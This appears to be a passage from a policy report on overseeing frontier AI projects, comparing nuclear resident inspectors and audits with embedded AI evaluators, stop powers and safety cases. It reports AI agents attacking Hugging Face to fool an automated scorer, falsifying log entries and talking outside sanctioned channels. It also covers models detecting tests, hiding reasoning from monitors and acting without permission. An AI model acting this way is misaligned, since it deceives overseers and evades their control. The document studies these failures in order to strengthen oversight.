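Most residents live near the plant, so they could easily become friends with the people they inspect. The NRC discourages them from social activities that involve plant employees and makes them disclose any earlier relationships with staff or contractors. No resident may stay at one plant for more than seven years. A shorter limit would reduce the risk of capture, in which overseers drift toward the outlook of the people they oversee, but the plant would more often have residents who are still learning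 how it works.

### The Safety Board's people on site

The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board also keeps resident inspectors, formerly called site representatives, at the main weapons sites, including Pantex, Los Alamos and Savannah River. They attend safety meetings, watch work in the plants and follow up on accidents and near misses. Unlike NRC residents, they work for an agency that has no enforcement powers.

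Each week they send a short report to the Board's technical director in Washington. A typical report might cover a failed ventilation fan, a botched emergency drill and a contractor's plan to restart some equipment. Few of these items would justify a formal recommendation, but a reader who follows them for a year can see which problems recur. The public could also read the reports until the Board suspended publication in 2026.

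These reports also let others check the residents' judgment. A problem that looks minor to the resident may look more serious to a specialist in Washington who has seen it at two other plants, but only if the resident reports it and the specialist reads the report.

### The hole at Davis-Besse

In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found a hole in the lid of the steel vessel that holds the reactor's fuel. The hole was about 4 by 5 inches and 6 inches deep, according to Nuclear Engineering International. It went through the carbon steel, so only a thin stainless steel liner held in the cooling water at that spot. If the liner had burst while the reactor was running, the plant would have depended on its emergency cooling system.

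The reactor's cooling water contains boric acid, which helps control the chain reaction. Water had leaked through a cracked nozzle, one of the metal tubes that pass through the lid, and the acid had eaten away the steel. An NRC inspection team found evidence of corrosion dating from at least 1998. Boric acid and particles of corroded metal had clogged filters in the plant's radiation monitors, and acid had built up on the cooling equipment inside the containment building.

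NRC residents were at the plant throughout those years, and at least one saw a direct sign of the damage. GAO (2004) reproduced a picture of rust and boric acid on the lid that a resident inspector had seen during the 2000 refueling shutdown. The NRC task force that investigated the failure noted in a working list that the senior resident had seen a plant report about acid on the lid and knew that joints above it were leaking. These leaks were a familiar explanation for the acid, and nobody pursued them.

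Visiting inspectors missed it too. According to the same list, they did not select the plant's reports about boric acid for what was apparently a periodic team inspection of how the plant handled its problems. They had to work from a sample of a large number of records. They could have asked the resident inspectors which reports were most worrying, but the residents did not regard the boric acid reports as urgent.

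The task force concluded that the damage was preventable. *Reactor Vessel Head Degradation* summarizes the causes the task force identified: the plant's owner failed to give safety problems enough attention; the NRC, the owner and the industry failed to follow up on experience at other plants; and the NRC failed to put together information it already had. Only two similar cases of corrosion had occurred before, both in 1987, so a resident inspector could have spent a career without seeing one.

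The discovery began with specialists looking at the industry as a whole. In 2001, after several other plants had found cracked nozzles, the NRC told owners of this type of reactor to report on the condition of theirs. The resulting inspection at Davis-Besse found cracks, and workers discovered the hole while repairing them. From March 12 to April 5, an NRC team that included a materials engineer, two senior reactor inspectors and the plant's resident inspector investigated the case (NRC, 2002).

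### The odds of catching a fault

Simple arithmetic shows why it matters how long a fault lasts. The numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for an AI project.

Suppose an unsafe condition lasts 10 days and auditors make a one-day visit every 90 days. If the condition starts at a random time, the chance that a visit falls within it is 10/90, or about 11 percent. If auditors notice the condition 80 percent of the time during such a visit, their chance of catching it is 0.11 × 0.8, or about 9 percent. A five-day audit would do somewhat better, overlapping with the condition about 17 percent of the time. But managers who know the date can tidy up beforehand, which would lower the chance of detection.

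Suppose a resident has a 30 percent chance of noticing the same condition on any working day. The chance of missing it on all of the roughly seven working days in a ten-day period is 0.7⁷, or about 8 percent, so the resident catches it about 92 percent of the time. Being present every day matters more than being very good at spotting the problem on a single day.

Capture can remove much of this advantage. A resident who has heard many reassuring explanations from the staff may start to accept them without checking. If the daily chance of noticing the condition falls to 5 percent, the resident catches it only 30 percent of the time. The daily chance would have to fall to about 1.3 percent before the resident did no better than the auditors.

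Periodic audits are more likely than a resident inspector to find a lasting design flaw. Suppose a monitoring system has a blind spot that lasts a year and that only a specialist is likely to recognize. Four audits during that year would each have an 80 percent chance of finding it, while a resident without the specialist's training might have a one-in-a-thousand chance each day.

| Fault | Quarterly audit catches it | Resident catches it |
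|---|---|---|
| 10-day condition, alert resident (30% a day) | 9% | 92% |
| 10-day condition, captured resident (5% a day) | 9% | 30% |
| One-year design flaw, resident without specialist training (0.1% a day) | More than 99% | 22% |

These figures assume that each day or visit is an independent chance to notice the fault. That assumption was badly wrong at Davis-Besse, where the corrosion lasted about four years. Over that period, the same formula would make discovery almost certain for an alert resident or a quarterly audit. But someone who accepts a wrong explanation for a stain one day will probably accept it the next. For the same reason, four visits by one audit team using one checklist are much less likely to find a fault than four visits by teams with different methods.

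Even when periodic audits are very likely to find a flaw eventually, the delay can be serious. If auditors visit every 90 days, a new flaw will exist for an average of 45 days before the next visit.

### What a resident would watch in an AI project

A resident inspector at a frontier AI project would read training logs to see which runs had started, whether a model's abilities had jumped unexpectedly, and whether engineers had changed what the training rewarded. The inspector would also review what AI agents had been doing and which alerts the staff had dismissed, and would check who was using unreleased models internally, for what work, and with what permissions.

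Changes to safeguards may deserve the most attention, because they are often small and temporary. An engineer might turn off a monitor for a weekend because it was slowing down an experiment, or give agents access to an outside network to finish a task. By the next audit, the engineer might have restored the setting and forgotten about it.

Software could do part of a resident inspector's job. The overseer could receive telemetry, an automatic stream of data from the project's computers, showing how many chips each run was using, which model version was running where, and who had changed a permission. Telemetry also runs at night and avoids the risk that friendships with the engineers will bias an inspector. It should be better than a person walking around the building at detecting anything that leaves a clear electronic trace.

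But telemetry records only what somebody thought to record, and it can't easily show why an engineer dismissed an alert. Agents may also interfere with the records. After the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, investigators estimated that agents had deliberately made false entries in about 7 percent of the agent transcripts examined. The cases they found were small tests and easy to spot. The overseer would still need copies of the logs on its own computers, in a form that neither the project's managers nor its agents could change later.

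A monitor may also raise few alerts because it misses things. In October 2026 METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, had spent three weeks trying to defeat OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents and had found several new weaknesses. A resident inspector who read the system's alerts every morning would have had little chance of finding these weaknesses, since an agent that evades a monitor sets off no alert.

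### Six days at OpenAI

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is the best public example of an outside investigation inside an AI company. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood studied how OpenAI's agents came to attack Hugging Face. They arrived on July 29, more than two weeks after the attack. OpenAI first gave them two days on site, then invited them back twice in August, for a total of six days.

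OpenAI set the period the investigators could examine, June 26 to July 13. They and OpenAI agreed that the investigation would not assess how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the security breach had spread, or whether OpenAI's own investigation and planned repairs were adequate. The investigators took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They interviewed nine researchers. They couldn't run the main model involved in the attack, which OpenAI had deactivated, or retrieve data directly from OpenAI's systems.

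The investigators got better data as they asked questions. At first they had about 285 agent transcripts, which OpenAI had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. On their third visit they received 1,196, selected by a simple search for agents that had used the main message board. They estimated that the full set covered a bit more than 90 percent of the agents' activity there. If the investigation had ended after the original two days, it would have relied on a much smaller sample chosen by the company under investigation.

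The investigators found that the agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. Early press reports had said the agents did it to get answers. Because of errors in the test, many of the agents could not complete their tasks honestly.

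The three investigators had far too much material to read themselves, so they gave most of the analysis to AI agents. These ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models known to have taken part in the attack. The agents missed data, invented differences between datasets and sometimes described malicious actions too kindly. The investigators saw no deliberate deception by the agents but said they might have missed it. Greenblatt later wrote that the agents' output was often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand", according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

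OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report and limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30. The investigators also admitted to informal pressure, because METR needs good relations with AI companies and they worried that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. This affected some of their decisions about drafting and redaction, though they stood by their conclusions. The NRC's rules about social ties would not remove this pressure. A legal right of entry would protect inspectors better, because they wouldn't need to be invited back. One commenter on the LessWrong copy of the report wanted the law to require companies to submit to such investigations after sufficiently serious incidents.

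The agents set up their main message board on the evening of Wednesday, July 8, and began the attack on Saturday, July 11. A one-day audit every 90 days would have had only about a 3 percent chance of falling within those three days. A resident would have had Thursday and Friday to notice something. Assuming a 30 percent chance of noticing each day, the chance over both days would have been about 51 percent. A resident who worked only on weekdays would have missed most of the attack itself, so an AI project would need alarms that reach an inspector at any hour.

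OpenAI's staff might have warned a resident inspector much earlier. Several of them told the investigators that these models had tended to create unauthorized message boards since at least May. Like the residents who knew about the leaking joints at Davis-Besse, they had a sign of trouble well before the accident. An outside inspector who talked to them regularly could have reported this tendency to specialists and asked what would happen if a thousand agents found the same board.

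### The embedded evaluators of late 2026

Embedded evaluators are outside testers who work inside an AI developer and have continuing access to its models and staff. On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to admitting them and giving them access similar to an employee's, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same.

On October 15, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun work. Six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with them as they would with colleagues. Anthropic has compared the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators station permanently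 in large banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which cites TechCrunch.

OpenAI's first agreements, announced on November 16 in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, are narrower. METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its attempts at tasks. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month study of whether models try to subvert the controls on them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's alignment tests, which measure whether models behave as intended. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will help OpenAI's researchers monitor and debug training.

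| Evaluator and company | People and time | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people | Like that of the company's risk teams, except customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | No company veto; METR can publicly dispute redactions |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Selected models, training data and monitoring records; staff whom OpenAI approves | Two reports; OpenAI can redact confidential information |
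| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December | A few models, including at least one internal one; selected tests and transcripts | No results about internal-only models |

Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an unapproved employee approaches Apollo's team, the team must bring in OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), a repost of an NPR report. By contrast, an NRC resident inspector can hear a safety complaint without telling the plant who made it. OpenAI said that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees and that no standards yet exist for this kind of work.

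Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of evaluators but thought the terms fell well short of what Altman had promised. He pointed out that nobody was checking whether OpenAI followed its own safety commitments. Three safety researchers made similar criticisms. They had worked closely on the Hugging Face inquiry before OpenAI recently fired them, and the stated reason involved improperly sharing information with outside safety researchers. Whether or not the firings were justified, other employees may now be more careful about what they tell an evaluator.

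OpenAI's pilots are closer to long audits than to resident inspection, because each has a defined subject and most have an end date. They could still be useful, especially for finding lasting flaws in training or monitoring. METR's position at Anthropic is closer to a resident inspector's, but Anthropic chose METR and no law requires the company to keep it.

Other evaluators at Anthropic have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs permission to publish. The consulting firm Accenture will also provide evaluators. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic will pay Accenture directly and already runs a joint business group with it. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.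 The NRC worries about residents' friendships with plant employees, but a business partnership creates a much larger conflict of interest.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six technology companies signed on September 29, promises outside review but gives little detail about its form. Anthropic describes the promise as working with "independent external auditors or evaluators", and OpenAI describes it as independent assessments of its safety controls, in a post quoted by ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. A yearly document review or a permanent on-site team could satisfy either description. The accord is voluntary, so a government that wanted one form or the other would have to write it into law.

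METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports show what a good document review involves. One of the earlier reviews, *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), drew on five passages missing from the public version of the report, a draft of Anthropic's internal review and written answers to more than two dozen questions. This material is enough to test whether an argument makes sense, but reviewers relying on it would have trouble discovering that someone had recently turned off a monitor.

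### Putting the two together

An overseer of a government project should use resident inspectors for faults that come and go, such as disabled monitors, temporary permissions, ignored alerts, rushed tests and agents behaving strangely. Specialist audits suit faults that persist, such as a weak safety test, a monitor with a blind spot, or a training method that teaches models to deceive. An audit should also cover the residents' own work, including problems they no longer report because they have grown used to them.

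The most important connection between resident inspectors and periodic audits would be a rule that any anomaly a resident could not explain within, say, three days would go automatically to specialists outside the site. The project's staff could offer an explanation, but only the specialists could close the question. Every audit team would receive the full list of open and recently closed questions and include one resident, as the NRC's team at Davis-Besse did. Some audits should be unannounced.

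Residents would have to rotate faster than the nuclear industry's seven-year limit requires, because the whole project could be shorter than that. A resident might stay for 18 months, with replacements arriving at different times so that somebody always knew the site. The overseer would need enough people to keep two or more residents at each site and respond to alarms overnight. Residents who found an immediate danger could halt the work only if the law gave them that power.

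OpenAI's terms for publication would need the most change before a government could adopt them. Under Transluce's agreement, the public can't read results about internal-only models, though the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete findings. In a secret project, that restriction would cover nearly every model, so the complete findings would have to go to the overseer and to cleared members of Congress. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI has also asked for time to fix problems before evaluators publish them. Such a delay is reasonable for a security hole that an enemy could exploit, but the overseer should still hear about the hole the same day.

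## The power to stop work

A resident inspector might find that engineers have turned off the monitor on a group of agents. If the law only lets the overseer comment, the inspector can do no more than write a report, but stop authority would let the inspector make the engineers shut the agents down until the monitor is running again.

Several other powers lie between these two. They differ in how much the overseer has to know and in who has to prove what.

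| Power | What the overseer must know | Who carries the burden of proof | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comment | Enough to form an opinion | The overseer, who must persuade the project | Work continues |
| Compelled reply | Enough to ask a specific question | Mostly the overseer, though the project must give reasons | Work continues |
| Delay | That the project has reached a certain point | Nobody | Work resumes when the time runs out |
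| Approval before proceeding | Enough to judge the project's argument | The project, which must show that the step is safe enough | Work does not start |
| Emergency halt | That something may be going badly wrong now | The overseer, at once or soon afterwards | Work continues |

In 1956, the Atomic Energy Commission's reactor advisers could only comment. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board can compel a reply, but like the advisers, it relies on someone else to stop the work.

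A fixed delay is the way of stopping work that requires the least judgment from an overseer. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an outline for AI legislation. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, it includes a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before developers could use a powerful new model to build its successors. To enforce that rule, an overseer would need to know only when training ended and what the model was doing afterwards. Anthropic plans to try a 14-day wait itself, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). But a waiting period ends on schedule even if the overseer has found a problem, and managers could let it pass without looking for any.

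An approval requirement leaves most of the safety analysis to the people who know the system best. The overseer has to understand the project's safety argument well enough to find flaws in it, but it doesn't have to discover dangers itself. If it can't follow the argument, it can withhold approval until the project explains it better. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses reactors this way.

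An emergency halt is for events like the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents over a weekend in July 2026. An approval process would not have helped much, because nobody had planned the attack or would have asked permission for it. The overseer needs its own live data and staff to monitor it at all hours, and it has to act before it has much proof. The law could therefore allow a short halt on reasonable suspicion and require stronger evidence for a longer one.

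### A stop power that is hard to use

Anthropic privately gave members of Congress a draft bill in 2026 that would let the federal government block dangerous models. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a law firm's summary, says the government could block a model only if officials could foresee it soon causing over $1 billion in damage, or killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control. Only the Commerce Department could act, by asking a federal judge in Washington, D.C., for an order.

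The harm threshold is fairly low. OpenAI's safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework*, defines "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The standard of proof is harder to meet. Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast on global risks, criticized the draft's terms in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*. By his account, the Commerce Secretary would have to approve the case personally, explain how and when the model could cause a catastrophe, and prove that nothing less restrictive would work. The judge would give the government's view no special weight. An order would lapse after 45 days, and the government would then have to prove the whole case again. Wiblin was unsure whether a credible 10 percent chance of human extinction within a year would count as "present or impending."

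Wiblin could also see why Anthropic wrote it this way. The company has fought with the Trump administration, and officials who dislike a company could use a broad stop power to extract political concessions from it. In a government project, though, a loyal official refusing to stop the work is a bigger worry than a hostile one stopping it for political reasons. Under Anthropic's draft, a cabinet secretary would have to go to court against a program the president had ordered.

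Safety advocates attacked the draft when it leaked, and Anthropic said it would revise it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). Amodei's November outline is broader and would require risk assessments before companies train models or use them internally. It would also let the government block training or use if a model's abilities passed set limits without matching progress on safeguards.

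### The board that Hastings-Woodhouse proposed

Hastings-Woodhouse would put the burden of proof on the project. She wants Congress to create an expert board led by civilians, with the same access to data centers, information and staff as on-site contractors. Its members should understand catastrophic AI risks in particular, she argues, because a long publication record in machine learning doesn't show that a person can judge those risks. Her proposal draws on interviews with experts in AI safety and governance, and she takes no position on whether the government should start such a project.

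The project could not pass any of these checkpoints without the board's approval:

1. Before pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns by predicting text.
2. After pre-training and before post-training, in which developers shape the model's behavior and skills.
3. Before internal deployment, which the board could allow for some purposes and not others.
4. Before each expansion of the model's permissions, such as access to new systems, data or computing power.

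At each checkpoint, the technical team would have to present a safety case, and a supermajority of the board would have to accept it. If the team couldn't make the case because nobody yet knew how to, the project would have to wait. A simple majority would be enough for easily reversed decisions, such as adopting a new test.

Hastings-Woodhouse also wanted any member of the technical staff, however junior, to be able to halt a training run at once. The employee would call a designated senior colleague and would need only that person's agreement. While on duty, this colleague would have no contact with the model, in case it had learned to manipulate people. The employee might have to justify the pause within an hour, and a credible concern would reach the board and a senior executive branch official within several more hours. If nobody settled the matter at a lower level, the board would decide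 whether to resume training. The president could also order a halt, for example in a diplomatic crisis.

She compares this with Toyota's factories, where any worker can pull a cord that stops the production line. Staff could use this power to sabotage the project, so she offers a weaker alternative in which they request a pause and a safety team quickly reviews the request. The project could probably tolerate honest mistakes. If 500 employees each caused one mistaken one-hour pause every two years, it would lose about 250 hours of training a year, or just under 3 percent.

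Two teams inside the project would supply the board with information. An internal audit team would check that staff followed the safety rules and look for ways the safety methods could fail. A risk monitoring team would estimate the probability of each kind of disaster at every checkpoint. Hastings-Woodhouse would keep the second team separate from the people who manage risks, because anyone who wants to proceed has a reason to produce a low estimate. A 1983 National Research Council report on chemical hazards drew a similar distinction between assessing and managing risks, but it didn't recommend separate staffs because they might stop talking to each other. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes frequent joint meetings to address this problem.

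Both teams would still belong to the organization they were judging. She suggests that a special inspector general could do the auditing, which would help because inspectors general have a legal right to an agency's records and can issue subpoenas. The risk team has no similar protection in her design, but an independent overseer could employ the team directly.

### Checkpoints when development never stops

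The four checkpoints are easiest to apply if a model moves through distinct stages. But a project might keep training a model for months while its researchers use recent versions of it, and it might change the permissions of thousands of agents every day. Even a board of full-time experts couldn't vote on each change.

One solution is to tie checkpoints to measurable events. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes this for reports to the project's leaders, which would be due at regular intervals, after a set increase in effective computing power (adjusted for more efficient training methods), and whenever a model showed a listed ability. In 2025 she found that OpenAI's policy required new tests at every doubling of effective computing power, Anthropic's at every fourfold increase and Google DeepMind's at every sixfold increase. Over a hundredfold increase, those rules would trigger six, three and two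 rounds of tests respectively. A board could use the same kind of trigger for approvals during a long training run.

For permissions, the board could instead approve a category, such as reading certain databases, and let the overseer's staff decide individual cases. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that the NRC's commissioners similarly delegate most licensing and step in to settle disputes. The board itself would decide whether to grant any permission to use the internet, alter a monitor or help train another model.

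The board could also make its approvals depend on conditions that must stay true, so that a project could not rely for months on a safety argument that was no longer sound. OpenAI moved in this direction in September 2026, when it published guidelines under which a training run should pause if someone discovers a flaw that may invalidate its safety case.

### Thresholds and tied votes

Hastings-Woodhouse would let the board decide how much risk is acceptable. Experts are well placed to estimate the chance that a model escapes control, but how much of that risk the country should accept is a political question. Congress could answer part of it by writing into law which outcomes the project must avoid and how sure the board must be before approving a step. The board would then turn these instructions into tests and limits. If Congress left this decision entirely to the board, a president could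 more easily dismiss the board's refusals as the personal caution of a few scientists.

Her proposal does not set the size of the board or of the supermajority. With five members and a two-thirds rule, approval would take four votes, so any two members could block it. Legislators would also have to specify whether the rule counts sitting members or all seats, because with one seat empty, approval would take three votes in the first case and all four in the second.

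The effect of a tied vote depends on the motion. Suppose an employee has paused a run and four members split evenly. A motion to resume would fail and leave the run paused, but a motion to extend the pause would also fail, and the run would restart. Hastings-Woodhouse lists resuming training among the decisions that need a supermajority, so under her design a tie would keep the run paused. The same rule should apply to the other steps that are hard to undo.

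### What a safety case contains

Engineers in other safety-critical industries used safety cases long before AI developers did, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan point out in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). A safety case holds only for the setting it describes, because a model that is safe on an isolated computer may not be safe when it has access to a bank account and the internet.

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts arguments that an AI system is safe into four kinds. A developer can argue that the model is too weak to cause a catastrophe, that the controls around it are strong enough to prevent one, that it can be trusted even though it could do harm, or that credible AI advisers judge it safe. The first argument is the easiest to check, but it stops working as models become more capable.

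Consider a project that wants to use a new model for writing code. A short safety case might look like this:

- **Claim:** For the next 30 days, the model can write and test code on an isolated group of computers without a serious risk of harm that staff fail to stop.
- **Argument:** The model can't reach outside networks. If it tries, a second model will alert the staff, who can shut it down within two minutes.
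- **Evidence:** A team of experts tried for three weeks to get out of the isolated system and failed. The monitor caught 95 of 100 staged cases of misbehavior. Staff completed all 20 shutdown drills in time.

Twenty successful drills are still consistent with a true failure rate of about 14 percent. The experts may have been less persistent than thousands of agents would be. The monitor's score is the weakest evidence because engineers invented the 100 cases, and a real model might misbehave in ways they hadn't thought of, or behave well whenever it suspected a test. Staff who receive no alert have no reason to act, so the shutdown also depends on the monitor, and the argument has fewer independent layers than it seems to have.

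### How far test results can be trusted

Passing a test is weaker evidence that a model is safe if models can recognize the test. Suppose that one model in ten would misuse its access, and that a test catches 80 percent of these bad models and never fails a good one. The chance that a model is bad then falls from 10 percent to about 2 percent if it passes. If half the bad models recognize the test and behave well during it, the test catches only 40 percent of them, and the chance that a passing model is bad is about 6 percent. If every bad model does this, the chance stays at 10 percent, though the overseer would see the same passing grade as in the other two cases.

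In 2025, Hastings-Woodhouse cited evidence that models can tell testing from real use and that some deliberately underperform. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI's September guidelines say developers should track whether models recognize tests and set levels at which this would block a training run. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to learn how an automated scorer worked, so it's reasonable to worry about models studying how their testers judge them.

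Tests can also miss problems that take a long time to appear. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks. Employees saw new kinds of failure that pre-deployment tests had missed, and the company paused access. It then built new tests from these failures. OpenAI reported that improving the model's results on these tests also made it behave more safely in real use, but the company had to use the model before it knew what to test for.

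A monitor can partly make up for weak tests by watching the model at work. Many models write out their reasoning step by step before they act, which developers call a chain of thought. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) defines monitorability as how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behavior from a model's reasoning and actions. A model that intends to cheat is easier to monitor if it writes this in its reasoning.

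InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI has found monitoring harder as models become more capable. Business Standard's *AI safety debate intensifies as researchers warn of risks, UN seeks rules* relays a less certain Axios report of deliberate concealment, in which unnamed sources said that some advanced internal models had hidden their reasoning or given misleading explanations that satisfied human monitors. If that is right, an overseer who relied on reading a model's reasoning could become more confident just as the evidence got worse.

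Tests still catch problems, as when OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra in September after it did worse than its predecessor on alignment tests. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes the Wall Street Journal's interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. She said the model was not always honest about what it had done, and sometimes pushed ahead without permission or used outside tools when that might be unsafe. Sam Altman called the decision fairly routine, since users would not have liked the model. A secret project would lack that extra reason for caution because it would have no customers.

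An overseer should treat a model's deception of its testers as a strong reason to stop work, and a passed test as a much weaker reason to continue, especially if the model may have detected that it was being tested.

### OpenAI's rules for continuing training

On September 28, 2026, the day the GPT-6.1 Astra decision became public, OpenAI proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, these documents would be full safety cases, a goal that OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls an "aspirational north star". The paper acknowledges that it is hard to make these cases as rigorous as those for aircraft or reactors because new behavior emerges as models become more capable.

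The procedure has some of the features that made the Navy's submarine certification work. According to 卜淑情's article *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, a staff member outside the training team would look for flaws in each safety case and write a dissent report with a separate risk estimate. The training team would have to respond. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, would then review the case, and any one of them could veto the run. If staff failed to acknowledge a high-priority alert in time, the run would pause automatically.

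A veto for each reviewer is stricter than Hastings-Woodhouse's supermajority, but all the reviewers work for OpenAI. The guidelines also cover only reinforcement learning, not later use of the model inside the company or by the public. In November OpenAI described separate safety reviews for those stages. It also said that it had introduced safety cases and that its stricter requirements were slowing releases. A government project could copy the dissent report and the automatic pause almost unchanged, but it would need to give at least one veto to somebody outside the project.

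### Why reactor licensing is easier

Reactor regulators can ask for a numerical estimate of risk. Hastings-Woodhouse cites the NRC's standard that a reactor design should be expected to have fewer than one large-scale core meltdown per 10,000 years. Engineers can't observe a reactor for that long, so they calculate the estimate from smaller failures that they can measure. Suppose a certain kind of pipe break happens once in 1,000 reactor-years, and each of two emergency pumps fails to start once in 100 attempts. If the pumps fail independently, a break with no working pump will happen about once in 10 million reactor-years.

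These estimates can be badly wrong. A flood might disable both pumps, or operators might cut back a working system, as they did at Three Mile Island. But a pump doesn't try to fail at the worst moment or act differently during an inspection, so engineers can learn a good deal about the next pump from measurements of past ones.

An AI project can't be as confident in multiplying the failure rates of its safeguards. If a model gets out of its isolated system once in 100 attempts and the monitor misses 5 percent of dangerous actions, the combined failure rate appears to be one in 2,000. But a model capable enough to get out is probably also better than average at avoiding the monitor, so the two safeguards may fail together. The next model will also be different, so its developers can't assume that the old rates still apply.

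The companies don't yet agree on a scale, either. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, Altman and Greg Brockman proposed industry limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before each new threshold, the first of which would concern whether they could reliably monitor the model. OpenAI wants to define the thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text.

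Perplexity is useful because it is a single number that developers can track as a model grows. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that the values are hard to compare between laboratories and don't capture gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. According to TechCrunch, as relayed by InfoCom, outsiders can't verify the values OpenAI has published because they come from its internal code. An overseer with its own access to the models could verify the values for a single government project, but it would still have to decide which value was dangerous.

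Rough thresholds can still change what developers do. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cited two reasons for tightening safeguards, one of which was preliminary evidence that its upcoming Astra model might reach the "Critical" level for cyberattacks. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that the company also paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it tightened them. OpenAI had written the threshold and judged the evidence itself, and it could have changed the threshold or its judgment.

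### An overseer that can't measure the risk

If nobody can measure how dangerous a model is, an overseer with the power of approval might end up useless. A timid overseer would approve everything, since it could never prove that a refusal was necessary. If the overseer were cautious, it would block everything, because the project could never prove that a step was safe, and the president would soon ignore or abolish it.

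Hastings-Woodhouse partly accepts this. She thinks the project should have to prove safety, but that nobody can yet write a complete safety case for models much more advanced than those of 2025. She concludes that long pauses are likely. If it became clear that researchers could not develop reliable tests in time, she would see that as a reason to stop making models more capable. *Safety Cases for Frontier AI*, a 2024 paper that favors the method, lists work that researchers and institutions still have to do before safety cases can inform important decisions.

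The choice is less stark for most of what a project does. An overseer can be fairly sure that a small model with no tools won't cause a catastrophe, and that nobody should give an untested frontier model control of the project's security. The difficult cases are in between, and there the overseer could approve less than the project asked for.

The overseer could grant provisional approval, such as permission for 30 days of internal use that would end unless the project presented what it had learned. The project would then have to keep justifying continued use, whereas Anthropic's draft bill made stop orders expire, so the government would have had to keep justifying them. Short approvals also suit a field in which some failures appear only in use, because the overseer could use records from the first month to decide whether to allow a second.

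The project could also narrow a model's permissions, for example by letting it write code but not run that code on other systems, or analyze experiments but not design its successor. OpenAI now thinks developers should train frontier models without live internet access. Narrow permissions make the safety case easier to write because the team has to defend only a few possible actions. They also make the model less useful, so researchers will ask for broader ones.

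Some steps are also much easier to reverse than others. Staff can remove an agent's access to a database in seconds. They can't take back model weights that somebody has copied to a computer outside the project, and it would be hard to remove a model's influence from a successor it helped design. An overseer that was unsure about the risk could be lenient about steps that are easy to reverse and strict about the rest. It would need proof that a step could be reversed, such as successful shutdown drills and complete records of where every copy of the model was running.

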